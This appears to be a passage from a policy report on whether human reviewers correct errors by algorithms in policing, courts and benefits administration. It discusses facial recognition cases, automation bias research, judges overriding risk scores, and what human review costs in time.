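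A second reviewer may catch fewer mistakes than expected, because both reviewers look at the same two photographs, and a pair that fools the first is likely to fool the second. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. With the same photographs, the rate is likely to be higher. Two reviewers who had only pictures of Thompson and his brother might both have confirmed the match.

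### Cameras in London and Cardiff

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, studied how officers checked facial recognition matches in six of the Met's early trials. The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers looked at the images and rejected 16 matches as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

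Davies (2019) reported for ABC News that 81% of the flagged suspects were innocent. This figure counts everyone except the eight confirmed matches as innocent, including the four people who disappeared and the 16 whom officers rejected by eye, although nobody checked who any of these 20 people were. The Met preferred to count errors as a share of all the faces it had scanned, which gave about one in 1,000. The station example shows why both figures can be roughly right.

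The officers' check probably spared some innocent people, but most of the 22 stops they made were of innocent people too. Fussey and Murray also noticed a presumption in favour of intervening once the system had produced a match. The sample is small, and the software has improved a lot since.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after facial recognition cameras scanned him twice in Cardiff, once while he was Christmas shopping. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the technology was unlawful. As Holgate and Farbey recount, the force's policies left too much to individual officers. The policies set no criteria for where cameras could go, and one watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could cover almost anyone. But the court thought the effect on a passer-by who wasn't on a watchlist was negligible,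 and that it didn't become weightier because many others experienced it too.

The Court of Appeal also held that the force hadn't done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The police had argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges didn't accept that this excused the force from testing the software, partly because people also make mistakes and are known to be bad at identifying strangers.

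The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024, and Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the new version. In December 2024, after they had filed the challenge, the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over the original stop. Thompson and Carlo lost their challenge in April 2026. According to the High Court's summary of the ruling, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy now sets clear limits on why, where and against whom the Met may use the cameras.

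To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with 200-metre sides and scores each one by the number, seriousness and frequency of its crimes. A hexagon can qualify as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for its police district. The Met can also draw on intelligence and its collective operational experience, which the court distinguished from one officer's "hunch". A senior officer must then decide whether the deployment is proportionate.

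Both British cases were about officers having too much discretion before the cameras go on, and the remedy was to replace some of it with fixed criteria. After an alert, under the policy, specially trained "engagement officers" use their own judgment to decide whether a match is viable and what to do about it. Neither ruling settles how carefully they must examine the match. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the 2026 challenge was framed narrowly and so left significant questions unanswered. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the Met's equality duties.

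Officers still have to decide what to do after a correct match. At the first four deployments in the Metropolitan Police record for January 2026, the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of them false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases. Many people are on a watchlist because a court has restricted what they may do. Finding them in a shopping street doesn't show that they have broken the restriction, so an officer has to ask them about it.

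### Arrests that began with a photograph

American police mostly use facial recognition after a crime, by comparing a picture of the suspect with a database. Such a search typically returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, whether or not the culprit is in the database. Nearly everyone on the list is therefore innocent, even when the software works perfectly.

In January 2020 Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The state police had compared a poor image from the shop's video with a database that included driving licence photographs, and an old picture of Williams came ninth on the list of possible matches. A detective put the picture in a set of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor. She picked Williams, although she had only seen the theft on video. He spent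 about 30 hours in custody.

Several people checked the match, but they all judged whether Williams looked like the man in the video, and the software had already selected him for that resemblance. Showing a witness a lookalike found by the search mostly repeats the search. A different kind of fact, such as where Williams was that day, would have tested the match.

Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted eight wrongful arrests across the country after facial recognition searches, and found that police had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. There may well be more, since defendants don't always learn that the police used the technology.

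Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. Before they can put a person from a search into a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of cases back to 2017. The rules on arrests and line-ups are better designed than a requirement for review by a second person, because they require new evidence rather than more attention to the old evidence. An outsider can also check from the file whether that evidence existed much more easily than they can check how carefully an officer concentrated.

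Elsewhere in the United States the rules vary by state and city, because no federal statute regulates police facial recognition in general. Since October 2024, Maryland has barred police from using a result as the sole basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest. Federal immigration agents apparently have more freedom to rely on a match. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, a senior Democratic congressman, said officials had told lawmakers that agents could treat a match from their phone app as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. If that is accurate, an agent is still involved but is allowed to trust the match over other evidence, the reverse of the rule for European air passengers.

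### The police case for more automation

No officer can memorise 16,800 faces. Without software, police rely on chance, descriptions or instinct to find wanted people, and these also lead them to innocent people. In recent years about seven in ten stop and searches in England and Wales have led to no further action. Karayigit and Çelikkaya note in *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice* that supporters of AI in criminal justice argue it can be faster, fairer and more consistent than people. Going by the Met's figures for false alerts, a stop that follows an alert is now far more likely to involve the right person than in the 2019 study.

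The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 173 arrests from fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, over about six months, and a 10.5% fall in crime there compared with the previous year.

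The arrests are stronger evidence than the fall in crime, which might have happened anyway. The announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras. The arrests show what the cameras achieved, but not what the same officers would have achieved in that time by other means.

A low overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. Of the Met's ten false alerts, eight involved Black people. According to the BBC, the force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Even in a sample this small, significance depends heavily on the proportion of people scanned who were Black. If it was a quarter, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 2,400 times. If it was half, chance would do so about once in 18.

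The British government plans to both expand and regulate police use of facial recognition. It has paid to triple the number of camera vans. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the government is also considering cameras at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute and an independent oversight body, which could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology.

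The planned law would allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be nearby. This is a sensible response to the base-rate problem because it raises the share of correct alerts. But a wanted person "could" be on almost any busy London street, so the condition will need to be stricter to make much difference at a railway station.

The government's announcement quotes a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who welcomes "a real police officer making the final decision", but it doesn't explain what that officer must check. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner reports in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that practice already varies between the forces he has observed. He also asks what "meaningful oversight" will look like, and is waiting for the details in a Police Reform Bill.

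A code of practice under the new law could borrow from Detroit's approach. Officers can't check an alibi in the seconds before a suspect walks past, but the code could let them ask for the person's name. If they doubt the match, it could forbid them to detain the person unless something other than the face supports it. Under that rule, the officers at London Bridge could have spoken to Thompson, but they would have had to let him go because they doubted the match.

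## Do human reviewers correct the machine's errors?

The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson suspected that the camera was wrong but carried on as if it might be right. Some reviewers never notice a mistake, some overturn a correct answer, and some give one group of people the benefit of the doubt more readily than another. Reducing one kind of failure can make another worse. For example, an official who learns to distrust the software will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

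Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. If there are only two possible answers, the error rate after review is:

*e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w*

Suppose software gets 10 of every 100 claims wrong. A reviewer who overturns half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones corrects 5 errors and introduces 9, so the total rises from 10 to 14. To reduce the total, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. This threshold rises as the software becomes more accurate. If it gets only 1 claim in 100 wrong, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

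The formula counts all errors equally, but an authority need not. If wrongly refusing a benefit does far more harm than wrongly paying it, a reviewer who can only turn refusals into payments may be worth having even if she increases the total number of errors.

### What the laws take for granted

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals, some of them only proposals. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen relied on officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. These policies rarely cited evidence that human oversight achieves its intended purpose.

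Green concludes that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies require of them. He adds that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool and to blame its errors on the reviewer.

The EDPS took a similar view in 2025, listing twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. These include the assumptions that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, that people and machines work better together, that supervisors know when to step in, and that supervisors' intentions fit the role. The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a failure, but several of the failures come from medicine or transport, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These examples show that an assumption can be false, but they don't show how often it is false in a benefits office. Green's claim is more general, so it depends more on the studies behind it, and some of the best ones appeared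 after he wrote.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an error of omission, an official misses a problem because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, the official follows the system despite evidence against it, for example by refusing a claim the software has flagged even though a payslip in the file supports it. According to Green, experts are susceptible too, and the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

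Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had identified the underlying difficulty in 1983. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well.

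The evidence on public officials is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with 605 and 904 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. This makes it less likely that officials defer to software because it is software, but they might still defer too much to both algorithms and human experts.

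Judges don't seem to follow risk scores blindly either. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, found frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance. Police in Spain seem more compliant. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95% of cases. But that figure doesn't show whether they followed it when it was wrong. Judges may find it easier to disagree with a tool because they are independent and no manager counts their overrides.

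People can also follow a recommendation because it protects them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges already had access to a prediction of each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that judges not set money bail (a payment required for release from jail) for defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

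Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants. Part of the rise may have come from a new duty to consider the predictions, which some judges had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the prediction.

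Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes who takes the blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame whoever designed it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe the same idea in a theoretical model, in which advice acts as a default and rejecting it carries a penalty. The Kentucky data fit this explanation but can't reveal the judges' motives. If it is right, teaching officials about automation bias won't solve the problem, because officials who understand the bias still have a reason to follow the recommendation. In Kentucky that meant leniency, but with a tool that recommends detention it would mean keeping people in jail.

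### Rejecting right advice

In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment with 554 online workers, who read short profiles of American defendants and predicted whether each would miss court or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. Those who saw it made more accurate predictions, but they would have done significantly better by copying the score. They were also bad at judging the score's accuracy and their own.

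Online workers aren't judges, and a profile of a few lines leaves out most of what a judge might notice in court. But other laboratory studies from that period also found people reluctant to change their minds. In one 2019 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

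It mattered a great deal which of the two was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the contrast:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

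Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for judging who is right when they disagree with the AI.

On average, then, a government can expect better decisions when it gives AI advice to officials who used to decide alone, but less accurate ones when it adds a human reviewer to a system that is already more accurate than its staff. The second situation is becoming more common because AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since 2023.

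Results varied widely around these averages, and most of the experiments weren't about legal decisions. Nearly all the experiments also gave the whole task to both the person and the AI and let the person make the final decision. Three instead divided the task between them in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but three experiments are too few to establish it.

### Why it is hard to tell whether an override was right

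In a laboratory the experimenter knows the correct answer, but in a real court the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. If a tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, researchers can later see whether the defendant returned to court. But if the tool recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, nobody can know what the defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

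The crime rate among defendants a judge releases may not hold for those the judge detains. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and the judge releases 80, of whom 8 commit a crime, and detains 20. If 10% of the detained would also have offended, 18 of the 20 detentions were unnecessary. But the judge may have detained those 20 because of something the tool couldn't see, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and they may have been far more dangerous than the others with the same score. Using the 10% rate for them means assuming that the judge's extra information is worthless, when the study was meant to find out whether it is.

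Judges have the same difficulty learning from experience. They may hear when someone they released commits a serious crime, but they never find out whether someone they jailed would have been harmless. Feedback seems to improve predictions, at least for beginners. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that lay people in a 2018 experiment predicted reoffending fairly well when they were told the right answer straight after each case. In later studies without immediate feedback, people did considerably worse.

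Researchers can partly avoid this problem when courts assign cases more or less at random, because strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants. If the most lenient judges release nearly everybody in a risk group, their cases show roughly how the whole group would behave, including the defendants whom stricter judges detained. Even then, reoffending is usually measured by new arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police look for crime.

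### Overrides in real courts

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the court instead released the 70% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, so a judge who merely prefers to release more people doesn't look like a bad predictor.

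The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so the group that did better than the algorithm is only about six people, and the estimates for individual judges are uncertain. The averages were robust to several ways of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct.

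An administrator would struggle to pick out the good judges, because they had similar experience and politics to the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. However, the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and their records showed that they detained people for having an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. They also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

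At the time of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, the only randomised trial in a real court was in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates risk from age and roughly eight facts about criminal history, then recommends cash bail or release on a signature. A judge saw the assessment in a random half of cases and decided the rest without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner et al., 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrest cases from the trial.

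Randomising makes it possible to compare unnecessary bail decisions despite the missing outcomes, because both halves contain about the same share of people who would behave if released on a signature. Each of these people is either released on a signature and behaves, which is recorded, or faces cash bail unnecessarily, which can't be identified from the records. So if one half has 20 more people per thousand cases who are released on a signature and behave, it must also have about 20 fewer unnecessary bail decisions, even though the total in either half is unknown. This works as long as seeing the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

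The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen them and 75.5% when the judge had. But seeing them did not significantly change the judge's error rate, overall or for any racial or gender group. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Following the PSA automatically would have meant more cash bail for people who didn't need it. So the judge improved on the PSA's recommendations, but was about as accurate without them. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the final results may differ.

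The two studies made different comparisons, so their findings on whether judges beat algorithms don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. The Dane County researchers tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including the risk threshold someone had set for cash bail. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend bail too often. A judge who ignores half of its bail recommendations may then seem to have good judgment without being good at telling defendants apart. If that happened in Dane County, moving the threshold would fix more cases than human review, at almost no cost.

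Virginia's judges have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, partly because judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. An earlier version of the paper also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. If officials gradually slid into rubber-stamping, one would expect them to rely on the scores more, though Virginia's judges were given a simple score rather than a finished draft.

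A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies was a little more encouraging about risk tools and found small falls in both imprisonment and reoffending. However, it rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report.

### Unequal overrides

Discretion to depart from a score can help some groups more than others. In Green and Chen's experiment, seeing the score led people to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in Virginia who departed from the recommendations tended to be lenient towards defendants with certain ages, jobs and marital status, but gave Black defendants longer sentences.

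Racial inequality can also arise when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the Kentucky study, found that the lenient recommendations helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow them. Suppose one judge, with mostly white defendants, follows every recommendation, while another, with mostly Black defendants, ignores them all. The state's racial gap grows, but checking either judge's files for bias would not reveal this because each judge is consistent.

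Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it among the 904 participants in their second experiment, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. They did not find it among the civil servants, whom they tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect may wear off.

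The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would correct discrimination by the machine. As the EDPS describes it, the 2025 study included field experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their employer's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implied.

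These were recruiters and lenders, not public officials, and a benefits agency has a legal duty to treat people equally. But agencies also have interests, such as reducing fraud or clearing a backlog. An agency would be unwise to rely on reviewers to remove a bias that helps it meet its own targets.

### No power to override

Sometimes a reviewer sees a mistake but can't correct it. Fear of punishment helped keep advisers at Polish job centres from overriding the algorithm that determined how much help unemployed people got. The EDPS reports that the advisers also had too many cases and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. These advisers rarely had a chance to use their judgment, so studying it would reveal little.

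People asked to oversee a whole system can be just as powerless to correct its errors. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The power to override is the easiest of these conditions for an outsider to check. A court can read the manual, see who has to approve an override, and find out what happened to staff who made one. An authority can also grant this power at once, whereas nobody knows how to make most judges as good as the best six in the mid-Atlantic study. But giving people more power to override will do harm if they usually choose the wrong cases.

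### Language models

Nearly all of this evidence is about tools that produce a score or a simple recommendation, whereas the AI that courts and agencies are now adopting can write a whole draft with reasons. The Dane County researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3, on the same bail cases. It was harsher than the judge and recommended more unnecessary cash bail. The test doesn't show whether a judge would have caught its mistakes, because the model worked alone. The result is also limited because Llama 3 is a 2024 model and received only twelve facts about each person.

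The EDPS cites a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. A language model can supply such an explanation for almost any conclusion. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

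The court rulings with invented precedents prove that some judges sign text they haven't checked. The rulings can't show how common this is, because nobody counts the drafts in which a judge found and removed the mistake. Courts could measure it by planting errors in some drafts, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests for other reviewers, provided they protected the parties from those errors.

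### What improved results

Reviewers do best when they have relevant information that the machine lacks. This seems to be how the better judges beat the algorithm. It also fits a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which Green cites as an exception to his general conclusion. They examined child welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of neglect and abuse to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

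Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had information that the algorithm lacked, and it made their decisions worse.

Another promising method is to ask people for a preliminary answer before showing them the machine's. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which this improved the joint result of human and machine. The method makes it harder to accept an output without thinking, and it records what the reviewer would have done alone. But it loses most of the time the tool was meant to save.

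According to the EDPS, seeing a system fail during training can reduce automation bias. Airport security inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted each one. Benefits agencies could do the same with invented claims, to give reviewers feedback they rarely get from real cases.

People may review a machine's output better when the machine is less accurate. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with low-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. This suggests that reviewers pay attention when they expect to find errors, which is another argument for planting some.

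### Is accuracy the right test?

Someone who values human judgment can object that these studies measure the wrong thing. A judge may be there to hear the defendant, show mercy or take responsibility, and rearrest counts don't measure any of that.

The strength of the objection depends on the decision. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who predicted it badly was failing at the assigned task. In sentencing, though, many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency, while it raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often. A judge who departs from the score because a defendant is young hasn't made a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following Virginia's recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young people.

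But judges' freedom to override the machine also produced longer sentences for Black defendants in Virginia. An authority has to look at who benefits from overrides and ask judges to explain the pattern, rather than count every override as mercy.

A risk score can also lead reviewers to give less weight to the values they are supposed to add. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk assessment, whether or not they followed its recommendation. A judge may therefore show less mercy because of a tool that doesn't measure mercy, and still believe that the decision was entirely her own.

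Review can also fail by standards other than accuracy, such as whether the person affected gets a proper hearing. A Polish adviser whose manager prohibited changes to the machine's result couldn't act on what a jobseeker told him, however patiently he listened. Researchers could test for this by checking, for example, whether written reasons answer the points a claimant raised, or whether new information from the claimant ever changes the result. The court studies described here measured release, sentences and misconduct, so they don't show whether defendants got a better hearing.

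## How much efficiency does human review cost?

Human review takes time, even when it does little for accuracy. Suppose an official needs *h* minutes to decide a case without software. With it, she spends *v* minutes checking each output, rejects a share *q* of the outputs, and decides those cases again from the beginning. Even if the machine works instantly, the average case takes *v + qh* minutes, so the greatest possible speed-up is:

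*h / (v + qh)*

This table applies the formula to a case that used to take an hour (*h* = 60). All the figures are illustrative.

| Kind of review | Checking time (*v*) | Share redone (*q*) | Minutes per case | Greatest speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checking | 12 minutes | 10% | 12 + 6 = 18 | 3.3 |
| Near-complete reconsideration | 45 minutes | 10% | 45 + 6 = 51 | 1.2 |
| Rubber-stamping | 1 minute | 1% | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 37.5 |

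More accurate software would improve these results a little by reducing *q*. But if the software never made a mistake and the official still checked every case carefully, the speed-up would rise only from 3.3 to 5.

The formula can also quickly test an authority's plans. Nevada wanted its AI tool to cut the work on an unemployment appeal from three hours to an average of five minutes, a 36-fold speed-up. To keep to that average, a referee could redo at most one appeal in 36, and only if checking took no time.

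The model ignores the cost of buying the software, training staff and dealing with its failures. It assumes that a reviewer either accepts an output or starts again, although many mistakes take five minutes to fix. It also ignores the possibility that a reviewer may get slower or worse over time. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a mathematical model of contract penalties, assumes that people become less able to oversee a system when it works well. Most seriously, the formula does not count the consequences of errors a reviewer misses, and it treats *v* and *q* as independent, although someone who checks less will find less to redo.

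### What officials have measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) provides some of the best official figures. In one pilot, a language model summarised asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Officials with access to the summaries spent 23 minutes less reviewing a transcript than a comparison group did, a saving of 32%. That implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49, making that step about 1.5 times as fast. A second tool, which searched the department's information about applicants' home countries, saved 37 minutes per case.

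The first figure, 23 minutes, is probably a little high. It excludes the time specialists spent checking every summary before officials saw it, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Participants also logged their own times. A sample of decisions showed no difference in quality, but the pilots were small.

Some officials saved very little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. Checking a single sentence could mean searching the whole interview. Adding page references would reduce *v* without making the check any less careful. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) describes an experiment with 206 American law students that also suggests design matters. When AI highlighted the important passages in a document, the students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries made no difference. This may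 be because highlighting, unlike a summary, doesn't create a second text to check against the original.

The Home Office deliberately gave up some speed by limiting what the search tool could do, so that officials would keep their autonomy and not rely too much on the tool.

There is much less evidence from the courts. Sargeant found no published evaluation of how AI tools had changed case processing times in British courts. In a parliamentary answer, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, the minister Sackman (2026) confirms that the government hasn't published an estimate of the time saved by AI transcription of hearings. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* reports that an immigration tribunal prepared decisions faster in a pilot, but gives no numbers. According to Computer Weekly, the justice ministry estimates that transcription could free 18,750 days a year in the probation service, but that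 time is spent on notes rather than decisions.

Results vary across related studies. Police in Hertfordshire, England, saved no time with AI-drafted witness statements, because correcting invented details and clumsy storytelling took up all the time the tool saved. Staff at Britain's trade department reported saving 1.3 hours on each document they drafted, but the evaluation found no evidence that the department became more productive. In a randomised trial with 137 law students, AI raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of six legal tasks. Some of those students cited cases that didn't exist, so part of the gain came from skipping checks.

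These studies, all of which Sargeant reviews, mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models need less correction, so *q* should have fallen since then, but people still take about as long to read and think.

### What a small gain does to a queue

A modest speed-up can still matter a lot, because a backlog depends on the difference between how many cases arrive and how many officials finish. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases waiting, receives 1,100 a month and decides 1,000, so the backlog grows by 100 a month. Near-complete reconsideration, with a speed-up of just under 1.2, would raise output to about 1,176 cases a month and clear the backlog in eleven years. Careful checking would clear it in less than five months. An authority can therefore get most of the practical benefit without rubber-stamping decisions, as long as officials' time is what holds cases up.

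Human review is only part of the problem in India. Courts there had 56.4 million pending cases in July 2026, according to Telangana Today's *More than 5.64 Crore cases pending across Indian courts* (2026). Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026) reports that more than 81,000 lower-court cases were over 30 years old. By November the total had passed 58 million and nearly a quarter of judges' posts were vacant, according to *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026). These figures imply about 2,500 pending cases for each serving judge.

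If software drafted a ruling in each of those cases and a judge spent an hour checking each draft, the checking would occupy every judge full-time for about a year and a half, provided no new cases arrived. But the drafts would do little to reduce delays caused by absent witnesses. India's law minister attributes the delays partly to the complexity of the facts and to how well lawyers, investigators and witnesses cooperate. A retired judge told Mohanty that the main cause is slow appointments, since filling a vacancy can take up to three years. India's draft ban on letting AI decide cases would not prevent the government from appointing judges faster.

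American immigration courts cut their backlog in 2025 from more than 4.18 million cases to under 3.75 million, according to EOIR, the agency that runs them. The US Department of Justice attributes this to fewer new cases and to judges each completing about 31% more cases. That increase is small, and how the judges achieved it matters, because a judge can also finish more cases by listening less.

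### When delay breaches a right

The case against mandatory human review is strongest when delay violates people's rights. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time in criminal cases and in disputes over civil rights, which include many welfare claims. Article 5 entitles a detained person to have a court decide "speedily" whether the detention is lawful. If someone should be free but the officer who must review the case can't reach it for six weeks, the review requirement prolongs the detention.

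Scarce staff might also do more good on other work. Suppose software decides 50,000 simple benefit claims a year and gets 1% wrong. Checking each claim for 12 minutes takes 10,000 hours. If the reviewers catch half of the 500 errors and never change a correct decision to a wrong one, each correction takes 40 hours. In the same 10,000 hours, staff could give two-hour interviews to 5,000 people with complicated claims. If one interview in ten prevented a wrong refusal, that would be 500 wrong refusals prevented, twice the number of errors corrected by the checks.

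This is a serious argument against reviewing every case. One answer is that the right to a timely hearing requires the state to decide sooner, but doesn't require it to automate. In *Zimmermann and Steiner* (1983), two men who lived near Zurich airport had waited almost three and a half years for a Swiss court to rule on their claim for compensation for noise and fumes. Switzerland blamed the court's workload. The European Court of Human Rights held that a backlog excuses a state only if it is temporary and the state acts promptly to reduce it. A government that leaves posts empty can hardly use the resulting backlog to justify removing the remaining staff.

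That answer is fair to governments, but it doesn't help a claimant who needs the rent this month. Hiring and training caseworkers takes time, and some countries can't afford enough of them. The argument about better uses of staff has a different weakness, since a ministry may cut the freed posts instead of paying for interviews.

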